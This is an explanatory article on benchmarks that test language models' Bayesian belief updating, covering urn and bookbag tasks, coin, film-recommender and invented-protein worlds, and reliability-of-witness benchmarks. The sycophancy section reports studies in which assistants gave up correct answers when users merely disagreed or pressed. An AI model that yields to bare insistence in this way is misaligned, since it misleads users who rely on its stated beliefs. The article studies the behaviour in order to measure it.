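# Benchmarks with known Bayesian posteriors for testing how language models update beliefs

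## Bayesian updating and the need for a known answer

In a benchmark with a known Bayesian posterior, a language model receives evidence about a hidden fact and reports how probable it considers each possible answer. The test's designers invent both the hidden fact and the rules that generate the evidence, so they can calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe at every step and score the model by how far its probabilities are from those. Most published examples are preprints from 2025 and 2026. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) justify these benchmarks on the practical grounds that people mostly use language models in conversations where each turn brings new evidence, while most evaluations supply all the evidence at once and check only the last answer.

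### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

Suppose urn A holds three red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and three blue. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn, draws a ball from it, shows the ball and puts it back. The ball is red. How probable is it now that the urn is A?

Before the draw the answer was one half. That is the prior, the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before a particular piece of evidence arrives. A red ball comes out of urn A three times in four and out of urn B one time in four, so it is three times as probable if the urn is A. The factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood ratio into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its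 rival:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Here $E$ is the evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The first red ball multiplies the even odds by three, giving odds of three to one, a probability of 0.75. A second red ball multiplies the odds by three again, giving nine to one, a probability of 0.9. A blue ball has a likelihood ratio of one third, so it cancels one red ball. If the coin had favoured urn B, so that A came up only one time in five, the first red ball would have raised the probability of A from 0.2 to about 0.43. The correct final belief therefore depends on the prior as well as the evidence.

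Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and after $n$ independent pieces of evidence

$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(E_i\mid A)}{P(E_i\mid B)}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior for A and $p_n$ the posterior. Each red ball adds the same amount (about 1.1 in natural logarithms), each blue ball subtracts it, and the order makes no difference. On the ordinary probability scale this is hard to see. Three red balls in a row take the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.9, then to 0.964, and the steps look as if they are getting weaker although each ball carries exactly as much evidence as the last.

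The sum holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the urn is known. Balls drawn with replacement meet this condition, but reports from people often don't. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) analyzes the case of several reports from one source whose reliability is uncertain. If a source is equally likely to be always right or always guessing at random, one report from it has a likelihood ratio of three. Two agreeing reports, each from a fresh look, have a ratio of five rather than the nine that multiplication would give, because a source that was guessing the first time was also guessing the second time. If someone merely passes on the first report, the ratio stays at three.

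### Calibration, posterior fidelity and coherence

A set of probabilities can be judged by its calibration, posterior fidelity or coherence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right over many questions. For example, about 80 percent of the answers a person gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Decision researchers have long measured calibration by comparing the probabilities people state with their observed hit rates, as Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe. Posterior fidelity is how close a belief is to the reference posterior, which the tester calculates from the task's rules, and it can be measured on a single case. Coherence is whether a reasoner's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they fit the world. For instance, the probabilities of urn A and urn B must add up to one.

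A player can be calibrated, coherent or close to the reference posterior without being the other two. A player who says "one half" for urn A in every fair-coin game is calibrated on that question, whatever balls he saw and whatever he says about urn B. A player who gives A 99 percent and B 1 percent after one red ball is coherent, but neither calibrated nor close to the reference posterior. A player who gives them 74 and 28 percent is close to the reference posterior but incoherent, because the probabilities add up to 102 percent. He is also miscalibrated if whoever picks the urns ignores the announced rule.

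The player who always says "one half" is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the evidence. Only a comparison with the reference posterior shows that he is under-updating, or moving his belief less than the evidence warrants. Over-updating means moving it too far.

### Why ordinary questions cannot score an update

Suppose a model assigns a 60 percent probability to a historical claim, then raises it to 85 percent after a user pastes in a newspaper clipping that supports the claim. To judge whether the increase was the right size, we would need to know how often such a clipping turns up when the claim is true and how often when it is false, and whether the model had in effect already counted it. Nobody has this information. The answer key only records whether the claim is true, so we can use it to grade the model's final answer but not the update.

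A bad update can still lead to the right final answer. After one red ball, players who put the probability of urn A at 51, 75 and 99 percent all name urn A, though only 75 percent is correct. All three players are right three times in four, so a test that records only the named urn gives them the same score.

The reverse also happens. Urn B produces two red balls in a row one time in sixteen. When it does, a player who says "90 percent for A" is wrong about the urn but has updated perfectly, while a player who stubbornly insisted on B is right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) draws a general rule from cases like this. An update should be judged by the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a false answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. Judging it by its outcome holds the reasoner responsible for information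 it could not have used. Over many urn games, the outcomes would show that the stubborn player updates badly, but only because every game follows the same rule. Ordinary factual questions each come with their own evidence, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

Researchers who study people faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who encountered it while designing information systems for the US Air Force, judged in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965) that it was almost impossible to determine the correct probabilities in real-world settings, and nearly as hard to make sure that different people brought the same background knowledge to them. His remedy was to build a partly artificial world with set probabilities, train people until they knew it well, and then test them in it. Economists still face this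 problem. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) note that one could forecast a basketball game from the score and the clock, but a bettor may also know about an injury, so it is dubious to call the bettor's belief wrong, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter controls what the participant knows.

### Bookbags and poker chips

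In the simple artificial world that became standard, an experimenter has several bookbags, each holding 100 poker chips. Some bags hold mostly red chips and the others mostly blue, and the participant knows the exact proportions. The experimenter picks one bag and draws chips from it one at a time, with replacement. After each chip, the participant estimates the probability that the bag is mostly red. In an early run that Edwards reports, the students also knew how many of the ten bags were of each type, which fixed the prior. They saw 20 chips in each of 24 rounds, could answer by intuition, and were never told which bag had been picked.

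The reference posterior is easy to calculate. If the majority colour makes up a share $p$ of the chips in each bag, each red chip drawn multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by $p/(1-p)$ and each blue chip divides them by it, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With 70–30 bags and an even prior, drawing twelve red chips and eight blue gives a difference of four, so the odds on the red bag are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97.

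The students gave much lower probabilities. Four of the five in that early run answered as though the majority colour in the 70–30 bags accounted for at most 56 chips in 100. At 55 chips, the same twelve reds and eight blues would justify a probability of only 0.69. In problems where Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999, students typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Edwards and his co-workers called this under-updating conservatism. A crude model that multiplies every step in log-odds by a constant smaller than one fitted it well. For students who answered by distributing 100 washers over two pegs, the constant ran from about 0.15 to 0.31. Others set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds, and the best of them reached 0.76. Part of the shortfall therefore came from how students had to express their beliefs, though most of those working in odds were still far too cautious.

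Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, supported the finding with three experiments. Participants usually revised their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. This conservatism did not depend on the prior or the number of chips, but it decreased as each chip became less informative. Paying people for accuracy produced more learning, and estimates came closest to Bayes' rule when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

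An older, more complicated task also showed a failure of coherence. Students watched predicted impact points on a mock radar screen and set four levers, one for each explanation of the activity (an enemy attack, a meteor shower and so on). Nobody told them that the settings had to add up to one, and for four of the five students the total rose as the points accumulated. Edwards and his colleagues thought the students raised the lever for the explanation that a new point favoured more readily than they lowered the others.

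The long-accepted summary that people are conservative, meaning that they update too little, now looks too simple. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that experiments with a single binary signal had almost all used fairly strong signals. Across the 21 papers in a standard survey, the signal was correct at least 60% of the time. They ran a version with decks of cards and 500 participants that included much weaker signals. People still under-updated on the strong signals, but they over-updated on the weak ones and treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. The proposed explanation is that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how far to move, so they move a moderate amount. Edwards's 1965 report contained a hint of this pattern, since students over-updated when the evidence was nearly worthless. A language-model benchmark that used only strong evidence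 would miss any over-updating on weak evidence, as most earlier human experiments did.

How people update their beliefs depends on the question they are asked as well as the signal they receive. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information under-reacted when inferring a hidden state and over-reacted when forecasting a future outcome. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, attribute such patterns to limited attention. In their account, someone who neglects one feature of a problem over-reacts to weak signals and under-reacts to strong ones, but someone who neglects several can over-react to both.

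Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, suggest that participants may have updated cautiously because they didn't believe the experimenter. They had some reason for doubt, since the draws in the classic experiments were often not random, and the experimenter could find a chip of the wanted colour by touch. If a participant thinks that the chip shown matches an honest random draw only four times in five, a red chip from a 70–30 bag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 instead of the official 2.3, and cautious updating is correct. I think this is a serious objection to treating all conservatism as error. But it can't explain every error in updating, because distrust of this kind only pulls a likelihood ratio towards one and so can't make a weak signal look stronger. A reference posterior is therefore the right target for a language model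 only if the model takes the stated rules at face value. A model that updates too little may be miscounting the evidence or doubting the prompt, and the size of its update isn't enough to tell which.

Samanta and colleagues based their tests of language models on the bookbag experiment, replacing the chips with coin flips and film ratings. However, neither task includes a user who argues with the model, as real users do.

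### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the habit of giving a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews two well-known demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that the assistants they tested sometimes gave up correct answers once a user disagreed. Laban and colleagues (2024), in their FlipFlop experiments, found that accuracy fell after a challenge as slight as a request for reassurance. The changed answers do not by themselves show whether or how the models' beliefs changed, because the experiments do not establish what else the model believed, what it took the challenge to be evidence of, or how it turns a belief into an answer.

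Even if a model's answers are sincere, it is hard to judge whether the model should have changed them. A user who says "no, it's urn B" may only be exerting pressure, meaning insistence, prestige or disagreement that carries no evidential weight. But the user may also have looked inside the urn, in which case the model should change its mind. A test that counts every change as a failure would penalize the model for doing so and give the highest score to a model that ignored every user. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a user's bare claim as evidence, usually weak, and fault a model only for giving it too much weight. Measuring that excess requires knowing the right weight, which nobody knows for a real conversation. *Resist and Update* (2026) and *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) avoid this problem by using a constructed world, where the same disagreement is evidence in one version of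 a task and only pressure in another.

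## Building a task whose posterior can be calculated

To build one of these worlds, a test designer draws a hidden state from a prior, generates observations from it by a known rule, puts some or all of that rule in the prompt, and calculates the reference posterior from the rule and the observations. In the urn game, the hidden state is the urn, the coin toss sets the prior, and the rule is the mix of balls in each urn. The prompt would describe the toss and both urns and list the colours drawn so far.

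Samanta and colleagues write all their tasks in one template. Call the hidden state $H$, the observation at turn $t$ $X_t$, and the thing the model has to predict $Y$ (the colour of the next ball, say). The probability of a complete game is then

$$p(h,y,x_{1:T})=\pi(h)\,g(y\mid h)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\ell(x_t\mid h,x_{1:t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, $\ell$ is the rule that generates observations and $g$ is the rule that generates $Y$. An observation may depend on earlier ones as well as on the hidden state, though in the urn game it doesn't, because the ball goes back each time. After $t$ observations there are two correct answers to compare with the model's:

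$$p(h\mid x_{1:t})\propto\pi(h)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\ell(x_i\mid h,x_{1:i-1}),\qquad p(y\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_h p(h\mid x_{1:t})\,g(y\mid h)$$

The formula on the left is the posterior over the hidden state. The one on the right is the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions from each hidden state, weighted by that state's current probability. After one red ball, urn A has a probability of 0.75, so the next ball is red with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Asking for both numbers is useful because a model might judge the urn correctly and still forecast the next ball badly.

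This calculation doesn't use the true hidden state, so anyone who has the prompt should be able to repeat it, provided the prompt contains everything the calculation uses. The prompts in several published designs omit some of this information, so a model's answer can differ from the reference posterior even when the model hasn't reasoned badly.

### A coin of unknown bias

The simplest design hides one number, the probability $\theta$ that a coin lands heads. Suppose that before the first flip every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally probable. A particular sequence of $n$ flips containing $h$ heads has probability $\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. Because the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to that same expression, which makes it a Beta distribution with parameters $h+1$ and $n-h+1$. (A single flip is a Bernoulli trial, so statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model.)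 The probability that the next flip lands heads is the average of $\theta$ under the posterior:

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,d\theta}$$

Both integrals have the standard form $\int_0^1\theta^{a}(1-\theta)^{b}\,d\theta=\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$. Substituting gives

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{(h+1)!\,(n-h)!}{(n+2)!}\times\frac{(n+1)!}{h!\,(n-h)!}=\frac{1+h}{2+n}$$

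After 7 heads in 10 flips, the answer is 8/12, or 0.667, slightly less than the observed share of 0.7. The flat prior has the same effect as two extra flips, one heads and one tails. Its influence is greatest at the start. The answer is one half before any flip and two thirds after a single head. The prior matters less as flips accumulate, and after 70 heads in 100 flips the answer is 0.696.

Samanta and colleagues ran 100 flips at each of three true biases, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and asked the model to predict the next flip as the sequence progressed. In one version, each flip arrives in its own message and every assistant turn contains only the word "Noted." In the other, every question comes in a fresh prompt that lists all the flips so far. The reference is identical in the two versions, so any difference between the model's answers comes from the format. Both versions also give a running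 total of heads and tails, so the model doesn't have to count.

The prompt describes the coin as having "an unknown bias" but omits the flat prior used to calculate the reference answer. A reasoner who expects most coins to be nearly fair might start with a prior worth ten heads and ten tails. After 7 heads in 10 flips, this reasoner's correct answer is 17/30, or 0.567, and the test would record an error of 0.1 even though the update was flawless. The gap shrinks with more evidence, and after 75 heads in 100 flips the two priors give 0.745 and 0.708. A model's distance from the reference is therefore weak evidence of bad updating in the first few flips, but the same distance after a hundred flips is much stronger evidence.

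Samanta and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt that calls the coin fair, though they didn't use it in their main experiments. With that wording, the right answer is 0.5 whatever the flips show, so changing a few words in the prompt can change the reference posterior even when the evidence stays the same.

### A film recommender

The recommender task hides a category, the type of viewer a user is, and also asks for a prediction. Samanta and colleagues derived four types from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Some people rate nearly everything highly, and a model could identify them without learning their taste, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's ratings. They then reduced the genre preferences to a few axes, such as arthouse versus blockbuster, and grouped people with similar preferences. The groups were fans of dark and gritty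 films (12 percent), family and feel-good films (18 percent), mainstream blockbusters (28 percent), and arthouse and classic films (42 percent).

These shares are the prior, $\pi_k$ for type $k$. For every film $m$ and type $k$ the fitted model also has a probability $\phi_{m,k}(r)$ for each rating $r$ from one to five stars. A program samples a simulated user's ratings of 50 films from these probabilities, in a fixed order of films, and the model has to identify the type and predict the user's rating of a film $m^*$ outside the list. To get the reference answers, one multiplies each type's share by the probability that the type gives to every rating so far. If the product for type $k$ is $w_k=\pi_k\,\phi_{m_1,k}(r_1)\cdots\phi_{m_t,k}(r_t)$, then

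$$p(k\mid r_{1:t})=\frac{w_k}{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4},\qquad p(y=r\mid r_{1:t})=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p(k\mid r_{1:t})\,\phi_{m^*,k}(r)$$

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a user gives the first film two stars, and the four types give it that rating with probabilities 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.012, 0.072, 0.056 and 0.042, and dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.07, 0.40, 0.31 and 0.23. The family type rises from 0.18 to about 0.40 and becomes the most probable of the four. If the types give the film outside the list five stars with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the predicted chance of five stars falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

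Multiplying the $\phi$ terms assumes that ratings are independent of one another given the type. This would be false for real viewers, since a person who loves one film in a series will probably love the next. The assumption holds here because the program samples each rating separately, which is a good reason to simulate users instead of replaying real ones. Even after 20 ratings, the type remains uncertain. Samanta and colleagues report that the type the reference ranks highest at that point is the true one 82 percent of the time, against 25 percent for a random guess.

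The prompt gives the model only each type's share of users and average ratings of the 50 films, whereas the reference uses the full distribution of ratings. Suppose one type always gives a film three stars, while another gives it one star half the time and five stars the other half. Both average three, so the model can't tell from the averages that a five-star rating rules out the first type. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this, call the reference an upper bound, and expect some gap between the model and the reference.

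The film outside the list makes the problem worse. Samanta and colleagues leave it out of the profiles so that the model can't look up the answer, but the reference uses every type's ratings of that film. A model that has identified the user's type perfectly must still guess how that type would rate the film, at best from the genres it shares with other films. A poor prediction therefore partly reflects missing information, which weakens their conclusion, for this task, that models infer hidden structure without using it well in prediction. The question about the user's type is a fairer test because only the use of averages affects it.

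### Invented proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoids these gaps by putting the whole rule in the prompt. In its ProteinWorld, someone has found a protein and wants to know which of several invented classes it belongs to. Proteins have hidden attributes, each class has its own distribution of attribute values, and experiments give information about the attributes. A language model makes up the names, and a random number generator sets the distributions. The prompt contains the classes, the exact distributions, how each experiment works, the prior and all results so far.

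Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds, each with eight classes, eight attributes and six experiments. They made each class the true answer once per world, for 40 runs. The next experiment depends on the model's current beliefs, so two models can end up with different evidence. The researchers therefore calculate the reference posterior from the results each model received.

In the simple version the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and an experiment reveals one of them exactly. The likelihood of a result $y$ under class $c$ is the height of that class's bell curve at $y$:

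$$p(y\mid c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_c^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Filbry and colleagues work through an example world with four equally probable classes. An experiment measures an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index, and the result is −1.466.

| Class | Mean | Variance | Likelihood of −1.466 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 0.967 |
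| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | almost 0 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.000 |

Cryovitin's mean is much nearer to the result than Nebulase's, but Cryovitin proteins hardly vary, so a value this far from their mean is practically impossible. A model that merely looked for the nearest mean would still choose Xylocorein, and would then put the wrong class in second place. (The recipe that Filbry and colleagues give for the simple version would keep every variance above 0.1, and Cryovitin's is far below that. The slip does no harm here, because the posterior depends only on the numbers in the prompt.)

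In the hard version an attribute can depend on earlier attributes through squares and S-shaped curves, and each experiment returns a noisy or a yes-or-no result that mixes at least two attributes. To find the likelihood one has to average over all the attribute values a protein of that class might have, and the integral has no closed form. Filbry and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means replacing the integral with an average over random draws:

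$$p(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid a)\,p(a\mid c)\,da\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(y\mid a^{(j)})$$

The program draws $N$ = 30,000 imaginary proteins of class $c$ with attributes $a^{(j)}$, calculates the probability of the observed result for each, and takes the mean. The reference is therefore approximate, but the error is small. For a yes-or-no result, the standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.003.

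A more serious worry is that the experiments' results may not be independent. The reference, as Filbry and colleagues write it, multiplies the likelihoods of separate experiments, which is correct only if the results are independent given the class. In the hard version, two experiments can depend on the same attribute. If both used the same protein, multiplying their likelihoods can count some of the evidence twice, as it does with two reports from one source of uncertain reliability.

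Multiplying the likelihoods would be correct if every experiment used a fresh specimen, but the prompt describes a user who has found one protein. A model that took the prompt literally could reason correctly and still not match the reference. In the one hard case that Filbry and colleagues work through, the two experiments depend on the same two attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote a program that averaged the product of the two likelihoods over the same simulated proteins, as the one-protein reading requires. Its answer was within 0.014 of the reference for every class, but this case doesn't show whether the difference stays that small in runs of up to six experiments.

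### Probability problems told in words

Before researchers tracked beliefs turn by turn in these worlds, they gave language models short texts posing exact probability problems. The texts describe a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. Standard software can calculate any posterior in such a network.

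*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduces BLInD, a dataset built from random networks of two to ten yes-or-no variables. Its sentences follow fixed templates and describe meaningless events named after colours. In one example, the green event is true with 40 percent probability, and the pink event is true with 22 percent probability if green is true and 87 percent if green is false. The probability of pink is therefore 0.40 × 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.87, or 0.61. Asking instead for the probability of green given that pink is true requires a belief update, from 0.40 to 0.088/0.61, or about 0.14.

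Nafar and colleagues wanted a problem's difficulty to depend almost entirely on its number of variables. They allowed each variable at most one direct cause, filled the probability tables with random values between 0.01 and 0.99, and kept only questions that require every variable in the network. A problem with ten variables has 38 probabilities in its tables.

CLadder, an earlier dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2023, has more natural stories with up to four variables. It mainly tests causal reasoning, including what would happen if someone intervened. Most of its questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether one event makes another more likely. The answer shows the direction of an update but not its size. Nafar and colleagues adapted 100 of the stories by writing new questions with numerical answers.

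Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) used more realistic problems in *QUITE*. They cut 14 published networks on subjects such as medicine, severe weather and car insurance into 30 smaller ones, and allowed variables with more than two values. They also sorted most of their questions by the direction of reasoning. Causal questions go from a cause to its effect, and evidential questions go from an effect back to its cause, as the urn game does. Explaining-away questions ask about one cause after the reader learns of both the effect and another possible cause. For example, when a smoke alarm goes off, finding burnt toast makes a house fire less likely.

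Putting the probabilities into natural wording introduced some errors. A language model turned most of the tables into sentences, and the first author spent months checking them. Two other authors then reviewed a sample and judged 96.5 percent of the numerical sentences correct. The test networks average about 27 such sentences each, so at that rate roughly one sentence per network doesn't match the numbers used to calculate the reference answer. Schrader and colleagues found that most of the errors rounded a probability close to zero down to zero. Even this small change can have a large effect on the answer, because later evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

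All three datasets present the premises and evidence together and require a single answer. They can show whether a model can reach a posterior, but not how its belief changes as evidence arrives. The coin, recommender and ProteinWorld tasks can show that change.

### Stated rules and unstated ones

When the prompt states the whole rule, as in BLInD and ProteinWorld, the task mainly tests calculation. Nafar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could extract every probability from the text correctly but got most problems wrong when it had to do the arithmetic itself. We can infer little from this failure about how the model weighs evidence in conversation, where nobody gives it the likelihoods.

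Leaving the rule out is more realistic, but then the reference depends on what the designer thinks a sensible reasoner would assume. The coin task mostly solves this problem by treating the unknown part of the rule, the bias, as the hidden state and giving it a prior. Stating in the prompt that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely would have removed the remaining guesswork.

### World knowledge and memorised answers

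A model trained on text about *The Godfather* has expectations about the film's ratings before it is given any evidence, and these act as an additional prior that the reference posterior leaves out. Designers avoid this by using invented or neutral names, such as BLInD's coloured events and ProteinWorld's made-up proteins. Samanta and colleagues ran their recommender both with real titles and genres and with labels such as "Item 14" and "Feature D" in their place, and saw the same trends. Only the names differed between the two versions, so the comparison isolates their effect.

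Schrader and colleagues kept the real subject matter and checked for background knowledge in another way. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the evidence and the question without the premises. It got 3.1 percent of the answers right, and its typical error was 0.361, almost the same as the 0.363 from answering "50 percent" every time. Background knowledge alone was therefore nearly useless. This check does not show whether that knowledge pulls a model's answers away from the premises when the model has both, for instance when a table contains a surprising figure about car accidents.

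A model may also have seen the test itself during training. Schrader and colleagues concede that the probability tables behind their dataset, QUITE, could have been in the training data, since the networks were already public. ProteinWorld and BLInD come from generators, so anyone who suspects memorisation can produce problems with new numbers, which make memorised answers useless. Their formulaic text is also easier to replace than QUITE's sentences, which took months to check. But generation doesn't guarantee variety, because the 40 ProteinWorld runs share five worlds, and an oddity in one world would affect eight runs.

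### Giving the model and the reference the same information

As in the recommender task, the reference has an advantage in a second version that Schrader and colleagues made of their problems, which replaces every number with a phrase. A probability of 2 percent becomes "almost no chance", and 10 percent may become "improbable" or "little chance". They matched phrases to numbers with a survey of more than 100 people, and in one case out of ten they used the second-closest phrase to imitate the way people differ. The reference still uses the original numbers, which no reader could recover from the phrases. The researchers sensibly focus more on the size of the error in this version than on exact matches.

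Both gaps look fixable. A designer could treat each phrase as evidence about the number behind it and average over the numbers that people in the survey associate with it. The reference would then be less certain, as a careful reader would be. For the recommender, the prompt could give the full rating distributions of ten films. That would take 200 probabilities, as many numbers as the averages of fifty films that it contains now. Adding the film outside the list would take another 20. A model could then look up how each type rates that film, but it would still have to work out the user's type. As the tasks stand, comparing models that read the same prompt is reasonable because they lack the same information, but even a perfect reasoner could not expect to reach zero error.

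## How stated reliability makes the same statement evidence or pressure

In the coin, film and protein tasks, nobody tells the model what to conclude. The Bayesian-witness benchmark in *Resist and Update*, a July 2026 preprint by Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung, adds a user who contradicts the model. The prompt can state how likely this user is to be right. The contradiction is evidence when that probability is high, but it gives the model no information when the probability is one half.

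### The Bayesian-witness benchmark

Each problem has a hidden fact with two possible values, A and B, which are equally probable at the start. The prompt then presents cues with stated likelihood ratios. Suppose two cues favour A and each is right two times in three. Each cue doubles the odds on A, so together they raise the odds from even to four to one, a probability of 0.8. A third cue of the same strength in favour of B would halve the odds to two to one. The model reports an answer, a confidence and a caveat. Yang and Yeung record this report before they disturb the model, and measure later changes against it.

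They produce at least nine versions of the material. The main ones are these:

| Change to the problem | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Different writing style | Keep the answer and the confidence |
| Different prestige | Keep both |
| The user insists on the other answer | Keep both |
| The evidence now favours the other answer | Change the answer |
| The evidence changes and the user insists as well | Follow the evidence |
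| A reliable source supports the favoured answer | Become more confident |
| A reliable source asserts the other answer | Move towards it as far as its reliability warrants |
| A source that is right half the time asserts the other answer | Keep both |

The last two rows differ only in the stated reliability. A model that never changes its answer fails whenever the evidence changes, and one that always gives in fails when the user merely insists.

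Yang and Yeung also made a set of 320 problems that independently vary whether the claim is true, whether it agrees with the prior, how reliable the source is and how the pressure is worded. In some problems, an unreliable source happens to be right. In others, a source that the prompt calls reliable makes a false claim, and the correct response is still to follow the source, since nothing in the prompt reveals the error.

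### When an opposing source should change the answer

Let $p$ be the probability of A just before the source speaks, which is the prior strength of the favoured answer. The source names the correct answer with probability $r$, whichever answer that is, and it now asserts B. It does so with probability $r$ if B is correct and $1-r$ if A is correct. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{source asserts }B)}{P(B\mid\text{source asserts }B)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

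If we write $\operatorname{logit}(x)$ for the log-odds of a probability $x$, the new log-odds of A are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)-\operatorname{logit}(r)$$

A remains the better answer while this difference is positive. The logit increases with probability, so the difference turns negative exactly when $r$ exceeds $p$. The cues together are right with probability $p$, so a reasoner should side with the source only when it is more reliable than the cues. A source with $r = 0.5$ is called a null source, because its logit is zero and it leaves the belief unchanged.

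Suppose a source with $r$ = 0.75 contradicts an answer A whose prior strength is 0.8. The odds on A fall from 4 to 4/3 and its probability to 0.571, so the model should keep its answer but with much less confidence. If the prior strength is 0.7, the odds fall from 7/3 to 7/9 and the probability to 0.4375, so the model should change its answer. The correct response to the same statement from the same source therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence.

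### The threshold benchmark

In September 2026, Yang and Yeung built a second benchmark around this rule for *Resist, Update, Reject*. When a source asserts the opposite answer, a model should keep its answer if the assertion is only social pressure (resist), change it if the source is reliable enough (update), and keep it if the source is unreliable (reject). The update and reject tests use the same template with different reliabilities, while the resist test uses a bare assertion.

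In the threshold problems the source's testimony includes its own value of $r$, with a sentence explaining that it reports independently and names the wrong answer with probability $1-r$. The prior strengths fall into bands at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the training problems use six values of $r$. The correct probability of the original answer after the testimony is as follows:

| Stated reliability | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
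|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The model should change its answer wherever the figure is below one half. In the four cells where it is exactly one half, the two answers are equally good, though the benchmark's rule counts only keeping the original answer as correct.

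Yang and Yeung argue that a model can't succeed by learning one response for each value of $r$, because at $r$ = 0.8 it should change its answer when $p$ = 0.7 but not when $p$ = 0.9. Such a model can't score perfectly, but one that ignores the cues and changes its answer whenever $r$ is at least 0.9 is right in 20 of the 24 cells, or 83 percent if all cells are equally common. Accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model compares $r$ with $p$. A better measure, which Yang and Yeung also estimate separately for each prior strength, is the reliability at which the model changes its answer half the time. This threshold rises with $p$ if the model follows the rule and stays the same if the model responds only to $r$.

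None of the benchmark's measures captures how far the belief moves. At $p$ = 0.9 and $r$ = 0.8, the correct probability falls to 0.69, but a model that stays at 0.9 gets full credit for keeping its answer. The benchmark could also score the size of the change, because the reference posterior exists for every cell.

Yang and Yeung test whether a trained model has learned the rule or only the training examples by holding back the reliabilities 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 for testing. They also train only on decimals and test on percentages ("correct 75% of the time") and frequencies ("correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases"). A careful reader may not take the frequency wording to mean 0.75. If it describes a record of only four cases, the formula for the coin of unknown bias gives a reliability of (1 + 3)/(2 + 4), or 0.667. Against a prior strength of 0.7, a change is correct at a reliability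 of 0.75 but not at 0.667. The word "about" suggests a general rate, but a model could sensibly read the phrase as a tiny sample and be marked wrong. The July benchmark has a similar ambiguity in one check, which replaces the reliability figure with a record of 8 correct answers out of the last 10. With a flat prior, that record gives 0.75, not 0.8.

In another set of problems, the source's prestige conflicts with its accuracy. One problem cites "a senior expert whose audited accuracy on cases like this is 50%", and the model should keep its answer. Another cites an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%, whom the model should follow. A model that has only learned to trust experts gets both problems wrong.

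### The model's own belief and the calculated one

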